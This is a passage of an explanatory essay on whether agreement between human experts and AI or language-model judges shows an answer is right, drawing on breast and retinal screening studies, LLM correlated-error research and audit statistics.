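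A threshold that suits old images may not suit new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI on 9,266 new cases in London without affecting the women's care. They had set its thresholds using images from years earlier, and it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer equipment probably contributed to the high initial rates. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women screened with a newer machine and 6.3% of those screened with its predecessor.

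A jump in disagreements would alert a centre to a change like this, as in the earlier example of the new camera. A change that makes the AI flag too few women is harder to notice, although the first reader can still catch the cancers the AI misses.

### Consensus compared with triage

In triage, the AI's score determines how many humans read a mammogram. Some versions dismiss the lowest-risk cases without a human reading. Decision referral, the double threshold described earlier, also recalls the highest-risk women automatically.

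Sossavi and colleagues found that triage and AI as an independent second reader both detected about as many cancers as ordinary reading, with ratios of 1.02 and 0.98 respectively. Triage reduced recalls by 11%, while the effect of an AI second reader ranged from a small fall to a 90% rise. The 90% rise came from a study that recalled every woman flagged by either the human or the AI, without arbitration.

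Two studies in the meta-analysis tested both kinds of design on the same women, which makes the comparison fairer. The last two columns show changes compared with double reading by humans.

| Women and design | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls | Initial readings | Arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, human reading | 3.69 | 6.34% | – | – |
| Turkey, AI as second reader | 5.48 | 5.91% | −23% | +32% |
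| Turkey, decision referral | 5.43 | 4.48% | −70% | −29% |
| Sweden, human reading | 8.60 | 3.60% | – | – |
| Sweden, AI as second reader | 8.12 | 3.80% | −50% | about 0 |
| Sweden, lowest-risk cases dismissed | 8.19 | 2.81% | −49% | −28% |

Triage found about as many cancers as the consensus design in both countries, with fewer recalls and arbitrations. In Turkey it also needed far fewer readings. However, the Turkish researchers chose the AI's threshold after seeing the data, which may have made both AI designs look better than they are.

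The detection figures for triage also deserve some caution. Sossavi and colleagues explain that the studies agree closely partly because researchers set the thresholds to preserve each programme's existing sensitivity. Six of the 13 studies counted only cancers found at screening, so they could not detect when the AI missed a cancer that the original readers had also missed.

In a Danish simulation of decision referral with 114,421 women, the AI and the remaining human readers found 779 cancers, compared with 791 for ordinary double reading. They recalled 541 fewer women, and the number of readings fell by 63%. A programme short of staff might accept that result. But a fault that made the AI miss cancers could go unnoticed until women developed symptoms.

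### Trials in working screening programmes

ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish trial of 55,581 women, tested AI as a second reader. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers with a recall rate of 2.80%, while two radiologists found 250 with a recall rate of 2.93%. According to the meta-analysis, replacing a radiologist with the AI reduced the number of cases for discussion by 21%, while adding the AI to two radiologists increased it by 38%. Using AI as a second reader therefore does not necessarily increase arbitration.

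A later paper, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), describes the 38% increase as the effect of replacing the second radiologist, which conflicts with the table. It also cites a 2025 analysis of the ScreenTrustCAD discussions, in which radiologists gave the AI's warnings less weight than those of human readers. The London arbitrators may have done the same.

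In other prospective studies, radiologists saw the AI's output. The Swedish MASAI trial randomized about 80,000 women. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest AI score. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, with similar recall rates and 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The German PRAIM study, published in 2025, reported 17.6% more cancers with AI and no increase in recalls. These results support using AI in screening, but neither study tested whether agreement between independent readers makes an answer reliable.

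### When readers know that the first reader was an AI

The 2026 experiment by Sossavi and colleagues tested whether second readers treat an AI's opinion differently from a radiologist's. Four radiologists each read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reader was an AI or one of five radiologists, and whether they told the second reader which it was. Second readers always saw the first reader's marks, and their own decision was final.

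Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist, mainly because the second readers rejected more of the AI's false alarms.

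Despite the extra scrutiny, final decisions were right less often when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI's first reads contained more mistakes. Its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists who read first.

Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss cancers that the AI had marked. This happened 13 times, while they never dismissed a cancer that a radiologist had marked. Six of the 13 dismissals happened when the readers didn't know who had read first, so hiding the AI's identity might not prevent such dismissals. The AI's many false marks may have made readers doubt its correct ones too.

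These percentages would probably differ in routine screening, where only a few women in a thousand have cancer and readers can usually consult earlier images. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI. The experiment is better evidence of how readers respond to an AI than of how many mistakes they would correct in practice.

### Photographs of the retina

Some eye screening programmes also use double reading. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested an AI on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, all from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had independently labelled each photograph, so the researchers could reconstruct the hybrid confirmation tree from the AI's label and those of any two specialists.

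This took between 1.02 and 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for ordinary double reading. The results differed by disease.

| Disease | Share of cases found by human double reading | Share found with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9% to 96.8% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5% to 99.4% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2% to 95.0% |

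For the first two diseases, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For macular degeneration, the result depended on which specialists worked with the AI. One specialist saw the disease in 17.4% of photographs, another in 12.5% and the third in only 7.8%. Both combinations that included the first specialist found more cases than human double reading. The AI and the two more cautious specialists found 84.2% of cases, because the specialists often overruled the AI's correct positives, much as the London arbitrators did.

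The specialists were also much better at correcting the AI's false alarms than at catching the cases it missed. For macular degeneration, they corrected 64% to 94% of its false alarms, depending on the combination, but only 3% to 30% of its 67 misses. When the AI missed this disease, at least one specialist usually missed it too, so the wrong answer stood because either the first specialist or the tie-breaker agreed with the AI. For diabetic retinopathy, the specialists corrected about half of the AI's misses.

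Baek and colleagues built the correct labels partly from the same three specialists' answers, which may make human double reading look better than it was and hides any disease that all three missed. They also excluded photographs that their senior ophthalmologist could not label confidently, but a clinic would have to decide those cases too. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the AI.

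## Can agreement with a human validate a language model's answers?

The AI readers in screening programmes choose from a short list of labels. A language model can do the same, and researchers now use language models to label documents and rate other models' work. But a language model can also answer in its own words, and then someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing before a consensus rule can accept either.

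### When two free-text answers match

People who get an open question wrong seldom give the same wrong answer, so matching free-text answers are usually strong evidence that the answer is right. Suppose an expert and a model are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and their answers match 5% of the time when both are wrong. Then 99.7% of matching answers are right, compared with 94.1% when there are only two labels. The difference is smaller for questions with one tempting wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia.

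Whoever compares the answers can also make mistakes. Treating "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as different sends a right answer to needless review, which lowers coverage. Treating "Kennedy" as a match for "Robert Kennedy" may let a wrong answer through. In the example, the expert's and the model's answers differ in about 360 of 1,000 cases. If the person comparing them mistakenly matches 5% of these, the rule accepts 18 extra answers, about 10 of them wrong. Coincidence alone would produce only two wrong matches.

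People can disagree about whether even a short answer is correct. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia teams that played with AI systems. Two judges who marked answers as right or wrong agreed at least 95% of the time, and a third expert settled the rest. An automatic tool marked the AIs' answers.

A long answer, such as a legal memo, will never match another word for word. An expert could reach a conclusion first and then compare it with the model's, but reading the model's answer and judging whether it seems right is quicker. An expert who does this has not formed an independent judgment first, and a fluent answer can persuade them of a conclusion they would not have reached alone. Gor and colleagues studied which features predicted that an AI's explanation was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Signs that the AI had understood the question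 predicted correctness with 76% accuracy. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations, and these features predicted the choices with 70% accuracy.

### A human rater and a model rater

People who oversee AI systems can avoid the matching problem by asking for a rating instead of an answer. A human and a model each rate the same output, for example by marking a sentence accurate or inaccurate. If they agree, the rating becomes training or evaluation data, and if they differ, the output gets further review. With only two possible ratings, however, two wrong raters always agree, so the advantage of free text disappears.

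Some projects apply the rule to models alone. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three language models labelled 20,000 items on compliance with international accounting standards. When all three agreed, as they did on 11,161 items, the researchers reserved the item for training without human review. They prioritised the rest for human labelling. The annotators didn't see the models' labels, which can make labelling slower. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label emotions in texts when they couldn't see a model's labels.

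In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two human adjudicators reviewed up to 100 cases in which a data set's own label and the labels from two models did not all match. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a vote among all five labels decided the case, so the models' labels could influence the decision about whether they were correct.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested another way to combine human and model ratings. Human and model raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot, Gemini, was accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct ratings. The model rater, a version of Gemini that could search the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its final rating was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave that rating.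 The human raters were 475 people recruited online, who together gave about five ratings per sentence.

This method deferred to human raters based on the model's confidence, not on whether they agreed with it. It kept the model's rating whenever confidence was above 62% and used the most common human rating for the other 280 sentences.

| Who rates | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 |
|---|---|---|
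| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Humans alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model if confident, otherwise humans | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Same, with humans shown the model's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The humans did worse than the model overall but better where it was unsure, so dividing the sentences between them beat using either alone. In the last row, the raters saw web pages and quotations that the model had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Practice may explain some of that gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the model's ratings and confidence as well made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may slightly inflate the results.

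Under this arrangement, human ratings could not correct the model's errors on the 1,638 sentences where it was confident. Based on the published percentages, it was right on about 92% of these and wrong on about 125. A consensus rule would catch some of those errors. If the model's errors were independent of the human majority's, the two would agree on 73% of all sentences and be right on 96.7% of those. But people would have to rate all 1,918 sentences instead of 280, and accuracy would be lower than 96.7% if the model and the majority tended to make the same mistakes.

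Agreement was only moderately informative on the 280 harder sentences. Individual raters without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the model got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Agreement was therefore about 1.85 times as likely when the model was right as when it was wrong, which raised the chance that the model was right from 60.5% to 74%. For raters who saw the evidence, the ratio was about 2.2 and the chance rose to 77%. Evidence without a verdict did not make agreement less informative, unlike the advice in earlier experiments.

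### Training on agreed ratings

When developers train a model on ratings that it and a human agree on, the model also learns the mistakes they share. Suppose 100 outputs contain the same kind of fluent but false claim, which fools the human 70% of the time and the model 80% of the time, independently. Both are fooled by 56 outputs and both catch 6, so 56 of the 62 agreed ratings are wrong. Even if reviewers correctly rate the 38 disputed outputs and developers add them to the training data, wrong ratings still outnumber right ones by 56 to 44. A model that learns the most common rating for such claims would then be fooled every time. In the next round, it would agree with the human on 70 wrong ratings instead of 56.

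The reviewed cases can break this cycle if the human is fooled less than half the time. If the human is fooled 40% of the time, both raters are fooled by 32 of the 100 outputs and both catch 12. Training on only those 44 agreed ratings would train the model to give the wrong answer, but adding the 56 disputed cases, once reviewed, makes 68 of the 100 ratings right. Developers who discard disputed cases because they are slow to settle lose the examples that could have corrected the model.

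A model learns even less from agreed ratings in training if it was also the model rater. It already gave those ratings, so only the disputed cases can contain corrections.

Experiments in which one model learns from another's labels also suggest that disagreements are valuable. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, researchers trained larger models on smaller models' labels for 15 language tasks, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed more. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The larger models also learned things that training on true labels had not taught them. They were right on 42% of the examples that the smaller models got right but that they themselves got wrong when trained on true labels. A filter that kept only agreed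 labels would remove many of the examples that make this learning possible.

### Models that share wrong answers

Checking a model's answer with a second model costs far less than using a human rater, but when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this across over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, pairs of the 71 models tested gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the average for 349 models was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

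More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies had made them. On the four-option questions, having the same developer raised the rate of shared errors by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this pattern, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing an error.

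Consider two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. If they choose the same wrong option in 33% of the cases where both are wrong, the answers they agree on are right 98.0% of the time. If they do so in 60% of those cases, accuracy given agreement falls to 96.4%. It falls further if the models also tend to fail on the same questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures both kinds of overlap with a version of kappa, which compares observed agreement with expected agreement. Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each samples an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the same chance for two models that are as accurate as the original pair but make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. Unlike error consistency, this measure counts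 two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar, and question difficulty explained little of this pattern.

The same researchers had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that shares another model's misconceptions will tend to approve its mistakes.

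Larger groups of models can share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of them, every model gave the same wrong answer. Asking one model repeatedly is no better as a second opinion. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model may tend to give the same wrong answer each time.

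Agreement between models can still pick out easier questions. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) used three models to decide the outcomes of 1,189 questions on which people had placed bets, such as election results. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and 97.87% of those answers were right. Kota proposes sending the remaining questions to a human. But about 12 of the answers that no human checks would be wrong, and all three models read the same search results, so one misleading page could lead them all to the same wrong answer. Across all questions, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, and a confidence-weighted vote was only one percentage point more accurate than the best single model. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because some models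 that had been right switched to wrong answers that others gave confidently.

Agreement between two models therefore cannot replace an independent human judgment. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared agreement between models with agreement between models and humans on 100 items from school maths tutoring, where the task was to identify why a student was struggling. The label version of kappa was between 0.755 and 0.781 for pairs of models, but between 0.524 and 0.597 for each model and the labels two human raters had agreed on. The raters had reached only about 0.59 with each other before they settled their differences, so some labels were debatable. Even so, a researcher who looked only at agreement between the models would have overestimated how well they matched human judgment.

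In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that a human and a language model make a safer pair because they fail for different reasons. People get tired and overlook things, while models don't. Radpour calculates that a human who spots 80% of laboratory hazards and a model that spots 70% would together miss only 6%, assuming that their errors are independent and the human acts on every correct warning. Real errors are not fully independent, but in the earlier study of synthetic images, people shared far fewer errors with models than the models shared with each other. On the 280 hard sentences in the DeepMind study, the correlation between an individual rater and the model was only about 0.1, although choosing sentences the model was unsure about probably lowered it. A rater who secretly asks a chatbot for the answer removes this advantage.

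High agreement with humans doesn't prove that a model is right. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that experts agreed with a model's labels 95.7% of the time and with each other's 92.6% of the time. If each expert gave the usual human answer 95.7% of the time, a model that always gave it would match them at that rate. With two possible labels, and experts who depart from the usual answer independently, two experts would then agree about 92% of the time. The reported figures are therefore close to what we would expect from a model that reproduces the usual human answer, whether or not that answer is right.

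### Teams that saw two AIs agree or disagree

The trivia study by Gor and colleagues, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, shows how people use agreement. For each bonus question, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, then chose a final answer. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

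When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. They switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one AI was right. Confidence scores did little to help settle these disagreements. Teams that relied on the scores were right slightly more than half the time, compared with about 90% for teams that relied on their own knowledge of the subject.

The paper reports that teams that followed an agreement between the AIs were right 100% of the time, but this is largely due to how the researchers selected cases. They counted only cases in which the team's first answer or at least one AI's answer was right, which excluded those where the AIs agreed on a wrong answer and the team was also wrong. When the team and both AIs all started with wrong answers, teams found the right one only 5.5% of the time.

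Gor and colleagues write that when a team was right and both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the team abandoned its correct answer more than 10% of the time, but their detailed figures don't clearly support this. Teams abandoned a correct first answer in about 11 of 666 cases, and the two AIs didn't agree with each other in any of those 11. About eight of the 11 came from the 62 cases in which neither AI supported the team.

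The team gave its first answer blind, so a match with an AI is much like a match under a consensus rule. At least one AI matched the team in 604 cases where the team was right, and in 31 where the team was wrong and the other AI was right. These counts imply that 95% of matches were correct, although neither the teams nor a typical AI exceeded 60% accuracy alone. The 95% is an upper limit, because the 31 cases exclude any in which the other AI was also wrong.

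However, agreement was harmful when the shared answer was wrong. Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of those 31 cases, which accounted for about half of all the corrections they missed in the study. Teams that had been confident from the start kept it in 17 of 21 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for unsure teams. An explanation could sometimes overcome this effect. In one case, an AI nicknamed Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while the other AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence but cited the wording of the question. The players trusted the citation and switched to the other answer, which was right.

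## How can one test whether agreement is informative?

A clinic that uses a consensus rule takes a second look at disputed cases, so over time it learns a lot about them but almost nothing about the answers it accepts.

### Why checking only the disagreements misleads

A clinic might fill this gap by assuming that agreed answers are right. Suppose the expert and the classifier are each 80% accurate and have a kappa of 0.5. They agree on 840 of 1,000 lesions and are both wrong on 120 of those. The clinic biopsies the 160 disputed lesions and finds that the classifier was right on 80. If it counts all 840 agreed answers as right too, the classifier appears to be 92% accurate. With independent errors, the same procedure would give 84%, so it overstates the classifier's accuracy more when the classifier shares more of the expert's mistakes.

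Laboratories call this practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use a third test to settle the disagreements, and correct the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it. According to FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, there is no known valid way to estimate a test's sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even if the third test is always right. The corrections can only raise agreement, because laboratories recheck only the mismatches, which can become matches.

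The practice continues anyway. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 results on which a new test and the comparison methods differed. Although 34 remained unresolved, the reported agreement on positive results rose to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated the disagreements but avoided the bias by leaving its performance figures unchanged.

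With two labels, disputed cases show the difference in accuracy between the classifier and the expert, but not the accuracy of either one or the likelihood ratio of agreement.

Discrepant resolution is one form of verification bias, which arises when test results influence which cases are checked against the truth. A clinic that biopsies only suspicious lesions has the same problem, as does a clinic that treats its own final answers as the truth. Suppose a classifier and two experts, each 80% accurate with independent errors, form a hybrid confirmation tree. The classifier then matches the tree's final answer in 84% of cases, partly because its own label helped to decide that answer.

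### An audit of agreed cases

A clinic can find the missing errors with a random audit, in five steps:

1. Record the classifier's label, its version and the expert's answer for every case before either party can influence the other.
2. Select agreed cases at random, without telling the expert which ones. An expert who knows that a case is going to be audited may take more care.
3. Obtain a reference answer that depends on neither judgment. Anyone who provides it should not see the two labels or know whether they matched.
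4. Do the same for the disputed cases, or for a random sample of them.
5. Scale the results up to all cases and fill in the table of four outcomes, separately for each label and important group of patients.

The hardest part of the test is getting a reference answer to check the agreed diagnosis against. Cutting out a mole that both the classifier and the expert consider harmless may be hard to justify, so a clinic may have to follow the patients for a year or more. Follow-up can miss slow-growing cancers, and it can pick up new ones that nobody could have seen at the first examination. A panel of dermatologists is quicker, but it may share the expert's mistakes.

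The clinic should also keep the difficult cases in the sample. The FDA warns that leaving them out makes a test look better than it will be in use. If the reference answer for a case is unclear, the clinic can calculate the results twice, counting the case first as malignant and then as benign.

Suppose a clinic records 4,000 cases, with 3,000 agreements and 1,000 disputes. It audits 300 of the agreements and 200 of the disputes.

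| Outcome | Found in the audit | Estimate for all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 282 of 300 | 2,820 |
| Both wrong | 18 of 300 | 180 |
| Only the classifier right | 110 of 200 | 550 |
| Only the expert right | 90 of 200 | 450 |

When the expert agrees, the classifier is right 94% of the time (95% interval 90.7% to 96.2%). The classifier gives 3,370 right answers (84%), and the expert agrees with 2,820 of them (83.7%). The expert also agrees with 180 of the classifier's 630 wrong answers (28.6%). The likelihood ratio is 83.7% divided by 28.6%, or 2.9 (approximate interval 2.1 to 4.2). Agreement is informative for this pair because the whole interval lies above 1.

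Most of the uncertainty in that ratio comes from the 18 shared errors, so auditing more agreed cases would narrow the interval more than auditing more disputes. If the clinic had not audited any agreed cases, it would have entered zero for "both wrong". The classifier would have appeared 89% accurate, and the likelihood ratio would have been infinite.

A single random sample may still include too few cases of a rare label to check it well. If only 200 of the 3,000 agreed answers are "malignant", an audit of 300 will include about 20 of them. Even if all 20 are right, the true error rate for that label could be as high as 14%. The clinic should therefore sample each label separately and weight the results by how common each label is.

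### How many cases to check

If the true error rate among agreed answers is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random audits is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1% and 300 audits, this chance is 4.9%, so a clinic that finds no errors in 300 audits can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. The upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 1.2%.

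That may not be strict enough in screening. In the earlier example of a rare condition, 1 in 2,000 agreed negatives was wrong, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 6,000 audits without an error. In the London breast screening study, about 1 in 160 women whom a human and the AI agreed not to recall had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. A random sample of 300 of these women would have included no such cases about 15% of the time.

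Often a clinic wants to tell a good pair from a mediocre one, such as the earlier pairs whose agreed answers were right 94% and 86% of the time. To distinguish an accuracy of *p*<sub>0</sub> from one of *p*<sub>1</sub>, the standard approximation for the number of audits is

*n* = [*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)².

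*z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the lower accuracy if it is the true one. If the clinic accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and cares only about accuracy below 94%, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 and the formula gives 73 audits. A two-sided test, with a *z*<sub>α</sub> of 1.96, requires 90 audits.

An exact calculation supports auditing about 80 agreed cases. If the clinic audits 80 and raises an alarm when at least nine are wrong, a pair with 94% accuracy would trigger an alarm 5% of the time, and a pair with 86% accuracy just over 80% of the time.

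This plan treats the pair as good until the audit shows otherwise. A cautious clinic could instead demand evidence that accuracy is above 86% before it accepts any agreed answers. It could audit 92 cases and approve the rule only if at most seven are wrong. A pair with 86% accuracy would pass less than 5% of the time, while one with 94% accuracy would pass 81% of the time.

Smaller differences take far more audits to detect. Distinguishing 94% from 91% requires about 440, and the clinic needs that many for each label or group it wants to assess separately. Several moles on one patient also provide less evidence than the same number on different patients, because whatever misled the classifier and the expert about one mole may have misled them about the others.

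A clinic can also choose its sample size to get a given margin of uncertainty. *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit* simulated studies with 50 to 300 samples, half of them positive, and an expected sensitivity of 95%. With the type of interval it used, 50 samples would put the sensitivity between about 79% and 99%, and 300 between about 90% and 97.5%.

### What agreement rates can show without reference answers

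Reference answers are expensive, so researchers have long tried to estimate accuracy from the judgments alone. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the rate *a* at which two judges agree. With two labels,

*a* = 1 − *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub> + 2*e*<sub>12</sub>,

where *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are their error rates and *e*<sub>12</sub> is the share of cases on which both are wrong. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least the rate of disagreement. If a dermatologist and a classifier disagree on 32% of lesions, their average error rate is at least 16%. Agreement sets no such upper limit, because they could both be wrong every time they agree.

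The rate at which a classifier and an expert agree can't determine how accurate each one is, even if their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of cases if both are right 80% of the time, but also if one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%.

A third judge solves this problem if all the errors are independent and everyone does better than chance. The accuracy *p*<sub>1</sub> of the first judge then follows from

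(2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = (2*a*<sub>12</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>13</sub> − 1) / (2*a*<sub>23</sub> − 1),

where *a*<sub>12</sub> is how often judges 1 and 2 agree, and so on. If every pair agrees on 68% of cases, each judge is right 80% of the time. The better-than-chance condition is necessary because three judges who were each right only 20% of the time would agree equally often.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each judge gives each wrong label. It uses those error rates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, calculate accuracies more directly from how the judges' answers vary together. Both methods use which labels the judges gave as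 well as whether they matched. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises Platanios and colleagues' approach for ignoring which labels the judges gave. But Dawid and Skene's method still assumes that judges err independently for a given true label.

Shared mistakes can distort the results. Suppose a classifier and two experts are each right 80% of the time. The classifier's errors are independent of both experts' errors, but the experts have a kappa of 0.5 with each other. The classifier agrees with each expert on 68% of cases, while the experts agree with each other on 84%. The formula estimates the experts' accuracy at 91% and the classifier's at 72%. A clinic that believed these figures might get rid of the classifier, the only one of the three whose errors are independent of the others'. If a classifier had instead learned its mistakes from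 one expert, the formula would underestimate the other expert's accuracy.

Platanios and colleagues studied a system that sorts phrases into categories such as rivers and fruit. Its developers had deliberately based its classifiers on different clues, but pairs of them still made mistakes together roughly eight or nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When the researchers assumed independence for three of the classifiers, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible.

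They then allowed for dependence between the classifiers' errors and chose the solution with the least dependence that fitted all the agreement rates. With four classifiers, this reduced the average error of the estimates to 0.5 points. On brain scans, with eight classifiers, the estimates were off by 4.4 points. This method can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If three judges are each 80% accurate and every pair agrees on 84% of cases, the method would estimate that each is 91% accurate, because independent errors at that accuracy would produce the same agreement rates.

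With only one expert and one classifier, a clinic could use the Hui–Walter approach, which compares two groups of patients. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, lists its assumptions: the condition is more common in one group than in the other, sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, and the expert's and classifier's errors are independent given the true condition. The approach uses six independent counts to estimate six unknown quantities, so no data are left to test these assumptions. Sensitivity may differ between a referral clinic and general practice, for example, because patients in the clinic may have more advanced disease that is easier to recognise.

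If such models include dependence, the data may contain too little information for a unique answer, as *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) explains. But in the simulations in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, ignoring dependence exaggerated how much a second test adds to the first. The FDA notes that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracies, and recommends reporting a range of results. A small audit of agreed cases measures the shared errors that one would otherwise have to guess when using these models.

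### When consistent experts can replace an outcome

Sometimes the recorded outcome is a worse guide than the experts. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether the child will be placed in foster care. That outcome misses some children who are at risk and need help but don't have to leave their families. And if nobody investigates a report, nobody learns what an investigation would have found, much as nobody biopsies a lesion that everyone considers benign.

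De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore trained a model on the experts' decision wherever experts were consistent, and on the recorded outcome elsewhere. Only one worker had judged each call, so they had to infer consistency. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and selected the calls whose decisions it predicted with at least 95% confidence. They also checked that these predictions didn't depend on only one or a few workers. On 46,544 calls, the combined model predicted foster care placements about as well as a model trained only on placements, and it was better at finding cases in which investigators confirmed the report or offered the family services.

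They prove that replacing the outcome in this way helps if, on the consistent cases, the experts' decision matches the truth more often than the recorded outcome does. Nobody can check this condition from the decisions and outcomes alone, because experts who share a false belief are just as consistent as those who share knowledge.

In simulations with emergency patients, a model trained only on outcomes had an AUC of about 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Using experts' consistent decisions as well raised the AUC to 0.86 when the experts were very accurate on the cases where they agreed. When all the experts wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the AUC was still 0.81, because their decisions were too inconsistent for the method to adopt. It fell to 0.60 when they turned away every woman, because the method could not distinguish a completely uniform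 bias from expertise.

The researchers suggest comparing how often the model selects people from different groups before and after it learns from experts. The gap between men and women changed far more under the uniform bias than under the milder ones. Such a change is only a warning, because correcting a biased outcome would also change the gap.

If earlier biopsies have confirmed that dermatologists reliably recognise a type of lesion on sight, a clinic could use matching expert opinions in place of biopsies for that type. It shouldn't do so for melanomas that dermatologists commonly mistake for something else. Sometimes even the outcome can't show whether the experts were right. If doctors agree that a patient will die and withdraw treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm their judgment, even if the patient might have survived with treatment.

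### Changes in the data and in the expert

An audit measures the pair's reliability at one point in time. A sudden rise in disagreements can reveal a later change, but not if the change makes both worse in the same way. Suppose a new camera lowers the accuracy of both from 80% to 70% and raises their kappa from 0 to 0.24. They still agree on 68% of lesions, but their accuracy when they agree falls from 94% to 79%. Only continued audits would detect this. At 20 audits a week, a clinic would complete a new sample of 80 every four weeks.

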